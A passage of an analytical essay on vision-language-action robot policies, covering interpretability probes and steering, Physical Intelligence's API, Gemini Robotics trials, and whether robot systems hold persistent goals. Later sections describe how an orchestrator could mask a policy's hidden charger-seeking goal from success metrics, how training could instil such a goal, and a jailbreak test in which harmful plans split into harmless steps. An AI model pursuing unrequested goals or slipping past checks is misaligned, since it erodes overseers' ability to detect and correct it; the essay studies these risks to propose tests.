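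SmolVLA behaved most like a prompted service, failing all 500 episodes in which the prompt was empty. But a second version, fine-tuned on Meta-World instead, succeeded on 82% of the easiest tasks without an instruction and 85% with one. Fine-tuning can therefore determine whether a policy with the same architecture needs a prompt or hardly uses it.

The instruction does reach the later layers. In every model, a probe identified the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy. But when instructed not to do a task, π0.5 still did it in 29 of 30 episodes.

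All these policies had been fine-tuned on small sets of tasks in nearly fixed scenes, which encourages memorisation. π0.7 was trained on far more varied data, and Grant and colleagues say it is an open question whether its new abilities come from recombining skills or from having memorised more movements.

### Blending two tasks

In *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, Li (2025) tested whether π0 could recombine what it had memorised. Li ran the policy on 20 demonstrations of a task, recorded the activations at the words of the instruction and averaged them into one set of values, T. With the words blanked out, π0 succeeded on 28% of LIBERO's Object tasks, 16% of its Goal tasks and 23% of its Spatial tasks. Adding T at the blank positions raised success to 94%, 82% and 81%, so T contains most of what π0 takes from an instruction.

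Li also converted T back into words. The results were mostly gibberish, with an occasional "black" or "plate", but some of them worked as prompts about 70% of the time. Someone who knew only the ordinary instructions could not have understood from these prompts what the robot was being told to do.

Li then wrote 20 new tasks, each joining the beginning of one trained task to the end of another. For example, π0 had learned to put cream cheese in a bowl and to put the bowl on a cabinet, and the new task was to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. It succeeded on only 9% of the new tasks. Li's remedy was to add a changing blend of the two tasks' values, T₁ and T₂, to the activations:

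[(1 − α)T₁ + αT₂] − [(1 − α)T₂ + αT₁] = (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂)

Here α rises from 0 to 1 during the episode. At the start, the blend adds T₁ and subtracts T₂, which pushes the policy towards the first task. Halfway through, it adds nothing, and by the end it adds T₂ and subtracts T₁. With this blend, success rose to 83%.

π0 therefore had the necessary parts but didn't combine them without help. In another test, Li left the activations alone and simply switched from one task's prompt to the other's halfway through, which raised success to 69%. Most of the improvement therefore came from telling the policy when to change tasks. An orchestrator could do that without any access to the network's internals.

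The parts were also tied to places. In one scene, Li put a carton of orange juice where a wine bottle had stood during training and moved the bottle elsewhere. Given the words and internal values for picking up the bottle, π0 went to the bottle's old position and picked up the juice. This result is better evidence for routines tied to coordinates than the injections into π0.5's last layers, because π0 could still use the image to find the bottle. It also matches the behavioural tests in which policies reached to where an object used to be.

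### Memorised features and general ones

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, tried to measure how much of a policy is memorised. They trained sparse autoencoders on π0.5 and OpenVLA and sorted the features by when they became active. They called a feature general if it switched on briefly at similar events in many episodes, such as the gripper closing. They called it memorised if it stayed on for much of a single episode or scene. They labelled 30 features by hand for each dataset and used a statistical classifier to sort the rest.

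| Policy and fine-tuning data | Distinct tasks in the dataset | Memorised features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Goal only | 10 | 99.6% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 130 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID (real robots in varied scenes) | 1,545 | 89.2% |

The share of general features in π0.5 was about four times as high when it was trained on DROID as when it was trained on LIBERO, which suggests that varied data encourages shared parts. Longer fine-tuning seemed to make features slightly less general. Preventing the action expert's training signal from changing the backbone, as in π0.7, seemed to counteract this, though Swann and colleagues consider the evidence weak.

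These percentages are not weighted by each feature's importance. Four of the general features in LIBERO were each active in more than 99% of episodes, so the policy may depend on a few general features far more than on hundreds of memorised ones. The classifier also treats rare activity as a sign of memorisation, so it could misclassify a general feature as memorised if the feature represents an object that seldom appears.

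Steering gives better evidence that tasks share parts, because it changes what the robot does. Swann and colleagues strengthened a feature that is normally active when the gripper lines up above an object. In three simulated tasks with different objects, the robot moved above the right object and hovered there without picking it up. Strengthening a feature for carrying made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, in one case pushing a basket out of the way. The same change thus had the same effect on several tasks. Strengthening many other features that looked just as meaningful had little effect or an unpredictable one.

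Other teams have steered qualities that apply to almost any task. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, changed the speed and direction of movement in two VLAs, both in simulation and on a real arm. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used linear probes to decide how much to adjust the activations. Grant and colleagues report that this could change how π0.5 grasped an object and which object it chose, and that Swann and colleagues used features to steer π0.5's choice of object on a real robot when the prompt was empty. A person can therefore set at least part of the policy's task from inside the network, without words.

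### Predicting what happens next

A shared part could also be knowledge of how the world behaves. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, looked for such knowledge in 400 LIBERO episodes. They took the network's initial encoding of each camera image, eₜ, and calculated how much it changed over the next K steps:

Δe = eₜ₊ₖ − eₜ

Molinari and colleagues trained probes to predict this change from the activations at time t, for K equal to 1, 3, 10 and 30. They trained other probes on the encoding of the current image alone, and the best activation probes were more accurate than these in all four groups of LIBERO tasks. OpenVLA's layers had therefore added something useful for predicting what the camera would see. Molinari and colleagues call this an internal world model, and they found hints that it develops during training.

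At least part of the result has a simpler explanation. The activations also contain information about the movement the policy is about to make. If a probe can detect from them that the arm will move left, it can learn from its own training how the image will change. A fairer comparison would give the other probes the chosen movement as well as the current image. These probes also predicted only the results of actions the policy took, whereas a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense covers the results of actions it doesn't take as well.

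Each group contains ten tasks, so probes that work across a whole group suggest that the network represents upcoming changes similarly in all ten. Training a probe on one group and testing it on another would be more informative.

### Small networks that reuse the same dynamics

The clearest example of tasks sharing machinery comes from much simpler networks. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained recurrent networks, whose activity at one moment affects their activity at the next, on 15 short tasks. In a typical task, the network receives a direction, remembers it during a delay and then responds. Leaving out random noise, the activity h changes over time according to

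τ dh/dt = −h + σ(W_rec h + W_in u + b)

W_rec, W_in and b are trained parameters, τ sets how fast the activity h changes, and σ is a function with positive output. The input u includes the direction and a code for the current task, which serves as g. When the task changes, the weights stay the same, but the new input can change where the activity settles. The states where the activity can settle are among the network's fixed points, where dh/dt = 0.

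A network was trained both to respond in the direction shown and to respond in the opposite direction. The researchers gradually changed the task code from one task to the other and followed the fixed points. During the delay, the fixed points formed a ring, and each position on the ring stood for a direction. The ring remained as the code changed, so both tasks used the same memory to hold the direction of the response. The tasks differed earlier, while the direction was still on display, when the task code sent the activity towards different states.

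Driscoll and colleagues call such a reusable pattern a dynamical motif. Networks nearly ten times larger, trained without noise, also shared motifs, which suggests that sharing doesn't occur only because a network is too small to store each task separately. In networks like the one above, whose units could only be positively active, particular clusters of units produced particular motifs, and disabling a cluster worsened performance on the tasks that relied on it. Trained networks could also learn new tasks quickly by rearranging motifs they already had. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, a later set of test problems for methods of analysing networks, includes the same 15 tasks and describes their shared structures as a starting point for interpreting the networks.

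Such clean divisions are harder to find in VLAs. When Grant and colleagues removed one feature at a time, the share of cases with no effect on success ranged from 28% for SmolVLA to 92% for OpenVLA-OFT. They think removing a feature often has no effect because the networks spread each concept over several features. Driscoll's tasks also shared a few common elements, such as remembering and reversing a direction, so a network could reuse what it learned for one task in others. Such reuse is less useful for a policy fine-tuned on near-identical demonstrations in fixed scenes.

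### Looking for a common goal

The three readings of a generalist policy lead to different predictions about what is inside it.

| Reading | What should be inside | What researchers have found |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stored routines | Features that serve one task or scene, and damage that affects only that task | Most features in fine-tuned VLAs are tied to particular episodes, and π0's routines are tied to places |
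| Shared reusable parts | Features that have the same effect in several tasks, and damage that affects every task using them | A few such features in VLAs, and clear cases in small recurrent networks |
| One goal common to all tasks | Something that stays the same under every prompt and influences what the policy does in every task | Nothing so far |

Fine-tuned VLAs apparently contain both stored routines and shared parts. Neither finding rules out a common goal, because researchers designed these experiments to find out how a policy represents the task in its prompt. They could easily have missed a goal that didn't come from the prompt. For example, Grant and colleagues subtracted the activations for filler from those for a real instruction, which cancelled out anything present in both.

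One feature that Swann and colleagues found comes slightly closer to a goal shared across tasks. It became active in nearly every LIBERO episode as the gripper approached the place where the object belonged. In tasks with two objects, it responded mainly to the second, as if it represented completing the whole task. But a policy trained on complete demonstrations needs to detect when a task is nearly over, whether or not it has a goal of its own. Swann and colleagues' steering results cover the features for lining up and carrying, but not this one. An experimenter could test it by suppressing it after the robot had finished a task. If the robot then started again on an object already in its place, that would show that the feature at least influences when the policy stops.

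Developers could search directly for goals that don't come from the prompt, starting with a policy they had trained to head for its charger whatever the prompt. They could look for activations that were similar under every instruction and predicted movement towards the charger. If weakening those activations stopped the robot from heading there without harming its other skills, the method would have found the trained goal, and the developers could then apply it to an ordinary policy.

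Such a search would say less about persistence, since the activations don't carry over from one episode to the next.

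## How the policies are used in deployed robot systems

Whether anything persists between a policy's episodes depends largely on what developers build around it. Physical Intelligence rents out a policy and leaves the rest of the robot to the customer. Google DeepMind pairs its policies with a model that plans the work. In such a system, the planner, rather than the network that moves the arms, keeps the goal from one subtask to the next.

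### A policy for rent

Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a test version of the Pi API in October. An API lets one company's software use another's. A customer uploads recordings of a job, and Physical Intelligence's computers fine-tune a model on them. The customer can then run the new model remotely. The robot sends its observations and receives movement commands in return.

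Actor, which automates heavy machinery, used one of the models to operate a wheel loader in Utah. The loader scooped material into a dump truck with nobody in the cab. Almond spent four days working with the API, after which the two-armed robot it makes could smooth the edges of spacers used in the robot's own assembly. Physical Intelligence chose these examples, and its film of the wheel loader runs at twice normal speed, so they show that the policies can do such jobs but not how often they fail.

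This is almost literally a service in Drexler's sense, because the client brings a bounded job and the provider returns the movements that perform it. Fine-tuning also gives each customer its own version, so the wheel loader and the spacer robot would run different weights derived from a common base, as Barnett predicted.

Running the model remotely separates the instance from the robot's body. A data centre could compute one second of the wheel loader's movements on one computer and the next second on another without interrupting its scooping. Most of the applications in the announcement ran the model remotely, and some had trouble with their network connections. If the model works like π0.7, which outputs about a second of movement at a time, a robot that loses its connection for longer than that runs out of movements to carry out.

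### Trial results and who measured them

Google DeepMind released the VLA Gemini Robotics 2 and the orchestrator Gemini Robotics ER 2 in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented a new version of the VLA on November 10. DeepMind reported the success rates for both releases itself. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* took the July figures from DeepMind's charts and noted that the release included no independent tests and no count of robots in use.

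| Robot | Task | Success with Gemini Robotics 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 humanoid, Inspire hands | Picking up objects from a table / the floor / a shelf | 68.4% / 45.7% / 76.3% |
| Apollo 2 humanoid, SharpaWave hands | Unscrewing a light bulb / screwing one in | 92% / 36% |
| Apollo 2 humanoid, SharpaWave hands | Tying a trash bag / using a ziplock bag | 44% / 40% |
| Franka Duo, two arms with grippers | General picking and placing | 74.2% |
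| Franka Duo, two arms with grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |

The same weights controlled all three robots, but performance was quite reliable with simple grippers and much less reliable with five-fingered hands. A client therefore can't judge how well a robot will do a particular job just from knowing that it runs Gemini Robotics 2.

For Gemini Robotics 2.5, DeepMind ran tests on more than 200 tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives some of the results.

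| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

DeepMind summarised the improvement as 30% to 100%, depending on the type of task. *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model* (Dotson, 2026) gives this as the range of success rates, but the Chinese report describes it as a gain over the earlier model. If it is a gain, it must be an average over groups of tasks, because the success rate for the hanging cup rose by about 160%. Figures from the two releases are also hard to compare. In July, Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded on a dustpan task 32% of the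 time, but the earlier model in the November comparison never swept rubbish into the dustpan, so the robots or the tasks were probably different.

The trial closest to ordinary use took place on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), Apollo 2 robots sorted loose metal brackets into containers and succeeded 96% of the time. Gemini Robotics ER managed the workflow, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Jeff Cardenas, the head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said that a few weeks of further training had improved performance markedly and that performance dropped only slightly on the real production line. The project was still a proof of concept. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) adds that DeepMind did not disclose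 the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line.

The 96% describes the two models working together, and it may differ a lot from the VLA's own reliability. Suppose the VLA places a bracket correctly in 80% of its attempts, and the orchestrator detects every failure and triggers one retry. If the attempts are independent, the system succeeds 1 − 0.2² = 96% of the time. The figure also depends on what counts as a success. If it refers to single brackets and a container holds ten, the robot fills a whole container correctly only 0.96¹⁰ = 66% of the time.

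### Tidying a kitchen

DeepMind adopted this division of labour before 2026. SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted Parada in September as saying that DeepMind's models had so far done well at "one instruction at a time". *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes the arrangement that followed, in which an orchestrator breaks a complex task into steps the VLA can carry out and judges when each has succeeded.

Suppose someone tells such a robot to tidy the kitchen. ER 2 receives the request along with live video and lists the steps: put the mug in the sink, hang up the towel, wipe the counter. Developers can register a VLA as a tool, meaning a function that ER 2 can call, just as they can register a navigation program or Google Search. ER 2 calls the VLA with the words "put the mug in the sink".

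The VLA receives those words and the camera images, but it does not need the rest of the list. For the smaller VLA that runs on the robot's own computer, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* lists images, text and actions as inputs and actions as the only output. If the larger VLA has the same inputs and outputs, it returns movements but no message that the job is done, so ER 2 has to find that out by watching.

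Judging progress is difficult. Hansen and Xu tested ER 2 on sorting video frames into five levels of progress, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%. It chose the right level 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It did much better at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an accuracy of 91.3%. If ER 2 detects that the mug has slipped to the floor, it can trigger another attempt without restarting the whole job. If it wrongly classifies the mug as being in the sink, it marks that step as complete and the robot leaves the mug on the floor.

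The table lists the results expected from the design when an engineer restarts part of the system while the robot is working.

| What the engineer restarts | Does the tidying continue? |
|---|---|
| The VLA, between the mug and the towel | Yes, ER 2 sends the next instruction as usual |
| The VLA, with the mug in the gripper | Probably, because the images show the mug and the instruction is the same |
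| ER 2, after saving its list | Yes, if the new copy receives the list |
| ER 2, without saving its list | No, although the VLA may finish the current subtask |

A VLA that restarts between subtasks loses at most its recent images and movements, which mostly concern a subtask that is over. The mug is still in the sink, the list still has two items on it, and the weights are unchanged. The loss matters when it includes facts that the cameras can no longer show. If the robot has put detergent in the dishwasher and closed the door, the restarted VLA can't see the detergent, so ER 2 has to keep track of it.

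Hansen and Xu do not describe a restart test, but one of their experiments comes close. They tested ER 2 with a real VLA, a VLA in simulation and a person controlling the robot remotely, and it outperformed its predecessor in all three cases. An orchestrator that can work with a person in place of the VLA doesn't depend on anything stored inside a particular VLA. In a demonstration with Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, ER 2 fetched a snack by calling the robot's own functions for walking and moving its arm.

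The goal of a tidy kitchen is therefore in the orchestrator's working record, together with a model that acts on that record. It is not in ER 2's weights, since the same weights would work through a different list in another house. A different orchestrator could take over the list and finish the job. The goal counts as persistent relative to the VLA because it outlasts each of the VLA's episodes, but for the person who asked, the whole job is a single episode. Parada describes tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, and a tidying job of that length is still a bounded task in Drexler's sense. The system would come closer to a unitary agent if it kept a list for months and added items nobody requested.

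Even within those few minutes, the orchestrator can pause and resume a task, which the VLA alone could not be relied on to do. Hansen and Xu found that ER 2 stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed the work once the area was clear. During the pause, the intention to go back to the towel stays in ER 2's record, so it would survive an interruption that lasted longer than the VLA's memory.

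ER 2 can also coordinate several robots, such as an Apollo 2 and a Franka Duo. If one copy of ER 2 directs two robots that meet at a doorway, it can send one through first. The robots then serve a single objective, which identical weights alone would not give them. If we count agents by their goals, this system is more plausibly one agent than a hundred copies of the VLA in a hundred kitchens are. Running different VLAs on the two robots would not weaken that case.

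If the orchestrator holds the robot's lasting goal, anyone who can influence the orchestrator can change that goal. DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a test containing hundreds of dangerous requests that look ordinary. ER 2 resisted 82% of them, and Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model that DeepMind used in developing the new VLA, resisted 99.5%. A VLA would struggle to catch harmful plans that the orchestrator misses, because each step can be harmless on its own. For example, "pick up the bottle" and "pour it into the bucket" are ordinary instructions, and only the model with the full list of steps could detect that the robot was about to mix bleach with acid.

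The orchestrator therefore provides one of the control points that Drexler thought a single broad network might lack. An engineer can read the list, limit which tools ER 2 may call, or delete the objective without retraining anything. DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark tests whether the orchestrator refuses unsafe uses of the VLA and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

### What an orchestrator can hide

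Descriptions like these show where developers put the customer's goal, but not whether the VLA has acquired another one. A good orchestrator could make such a goal harder to notice. If a VLA tended to move towards the charger during every subtask, ER 2 would detect the lack of progress with the mug and repeat the instruction, perhaps several times. The robot would tidy the kitchen slowly, and a trial that counted finished jobs would record a success.

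A log of failed steps would reveal more than the success rate. If the arm failed in many different ways, the VLA would probably just be clumsy, but repeated failures that ended near the charger under unrelated instructions would warrant investigation. Developers who run robots for long periods would have such logs, but a product page that gives one percentage per task doesn't include this information.

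A trial on a single kind of job can also hide the vision shortcut. Sorting brackets correctly, however often, is poor evidence that the robot would stop or change tasks if the orchestrator told it to. Mercedes-Benz could test this by having the orchestrator ask for something else in the middle of a shift, such as leaving a full bin alone.

### When planning and acting overlap

The models separate planner and policy less sharply than a diagram of the system does. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes a VLA that can reason through steps before it outputs a movement, and π0.5 generates a text description of its next step before it acts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* says its VLA and orchestrator each have a specialist role but "operate as one powerful and versatile system".

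Using one network for both roles would not by itself put a lasting goal in the weights. In the kitchen, one copy of a model could keep the list while another copy of the same model moved the arm. Restarting the second copy would interrupt a movement, but the tidying would end if an engineer erased the first copy's list. If a single copy did both jobs, whether the tidying survived a restart would depend on whether the list was in the model's temporary context or in a file it could read again.

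A planner and a policy that share a backbone will probably share its mistakes, which makes them less able to check each other. Separate models can also make the same mistake, but a developer can at least replace one of them.

### Memory from one job to the next

Whether a policy carries anything over from one job to the next depends on how long its memory lasts and whether anyone clears it. π0.7 receives a few seconds of past images, which help it within a job, for example when its arm briefly hides a mug. These images could carry information into the next job only if the next instruction arrived almost immediately and nobody had cleared them.

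GEN-1.5's 30-second window is much longer than a typical demonstration, so a short task could begin while the previous one was still in the window. Operators prompt this model with recordings, so they would ask it to unzip a pouch by showing it someone unzipping one. If that recording stayed in the window, it could compete with the next prompt, and the robot might start unzipping the pouch again. The old goal would then have outlasted its episode, though only for half a minute. An operator could prevent this by clearing the window between tasks.

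A memory that lasts for days could be much simpler than this. Suppose a maker gives its kitchen robot a text file that the robot can read and write. After Monday's job the file might contain any of these notes.

| Note in the file | What persists | What happens on Tuesday if nobody gives an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| "The mugs go in the left cupboard" | Information | Nothing, until someone asks for a job that involves mugs |
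| "The dishwasher is half full" | Information, unless the robot treats unfinished jobs as orders | Possibly nothing, possibly more loading |
| "Keep the counter clear" | A goal | The robot clears the counter |

The note about the cupboard helps the robot do what people ask, but doesn't give it a task. A translator that remembered a client's preferred spelling would have the same kind of memory, and nobody would think it had aims of its own as a result. The last note does supply a task when no person has given one. That task might still be a client's goal, if the owner asked for the counter to stay clear. It would be the system's own goal only if the robot wrote the note without such a request, or kept acting on it after the owner cancelled it.

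The note about the dishwasher is the most difficult case because its effect depends on the policy that receives it. Without an instruction, many fine-tuned VLAs fall back on default behaviors, and a half-full dishwasher, whether in view or described in a note, could trigger one. So a developer who adds only facts to a robot's memory may also be adding goals. One test would be to give two identical robots, one with Monday's notes and one without, the same blank instruction in the same kitchen and compare what they do.

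Memory also affects whether restarting a robot fixes strange behavior. A policy that keeps no notes starts fresh after a restart. But if the behavior comes from a line in a saved file, the restarted policy reads the same line and the behavior continues. The owner would have to find and delete the line, which is easy if it is a sentence such as "keep the counter clear" and much harder if the memory consists of numbers that people can't interpret.

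### Learning from deployment

Experience can also carry over through the weights. Physical Intelligence says that its early customers ran into different problems, such as a garment that was inside out, an ingredient that wouldn't stay in a scoop and a part that landed in the wrong position, but solved them in much the same way. They collected demonstrations, trained a model, tested it on the robot and used the failures to decide what to record next.

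A failure on Monday can thus change what the robot does on Friday, which is the kind of persistence that matters here. But an engineer, not the robot, decides that it should learn from the inside-out shirt, then records people turning shirts the right way out and installs a new version. Skill and information about shirts persist in that version and reach every robot that runs it. If Physical Intelligence also used the recordings to train its next base model, that skill and information could reach other customers' robots too.

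Developers still have to provide a good deal of data for each new situation. When DeepMind adapted Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 to the SO101 robot, the success rate rose from 6.7% to 53.3% as the hours of data per task increased, according to the model's documentation (Google DeepMind, 2026). On the Dexmate robot, it rose from 24.4% to 75.6%.

People may come to do less of this work. DeepMind used Gemini 4 Argon to build simulated copies of real scenes and generate thousands of practice runs in them. The model also analyzed videos of robots and proposed reasons for their failures, and the improvements were then tested in simulation and on real robots. This automates part of the process between a robot's mistake and the next version of its weights. If new versions also replaced old ones automatically, the whole development pipeline, including Argon, would be close to a self-modifying system,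 with the VLA as its product.

Training by trial and error can instil a lasting goal as well as a skill, because rewards for finishing a task reinforce whatever behaviour helps to finish it. The CoinRun program learned to run to the right this way, and the tendency was stored in its weights, so it was present at the start of every new game.

A robot fleet could acquire the charger habit in a similar way. Suppose a maker retrains its robots every week to complete more jobs per day, and robots with full batteries complete more. Training could strengthen any tendency to move towards the charger, whatever instruction the robot is given. Training the robots to imitate only their most productive days could have the same effect if they happened to have charged often on those days. Each new version would inherit the tendency, and restarting the robot or clearing its notes would not remove it.

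The maker could test whether training has kept a goal by saving old versions of the policy and giving each one the same blank and unrelated instructions. A new version that folds shirts better shows only that training has kept a skill. Training would have kept a goal if successive versions went to the charger increasingly often during jobs unrelated to charging, and went around obstacles to reach it.
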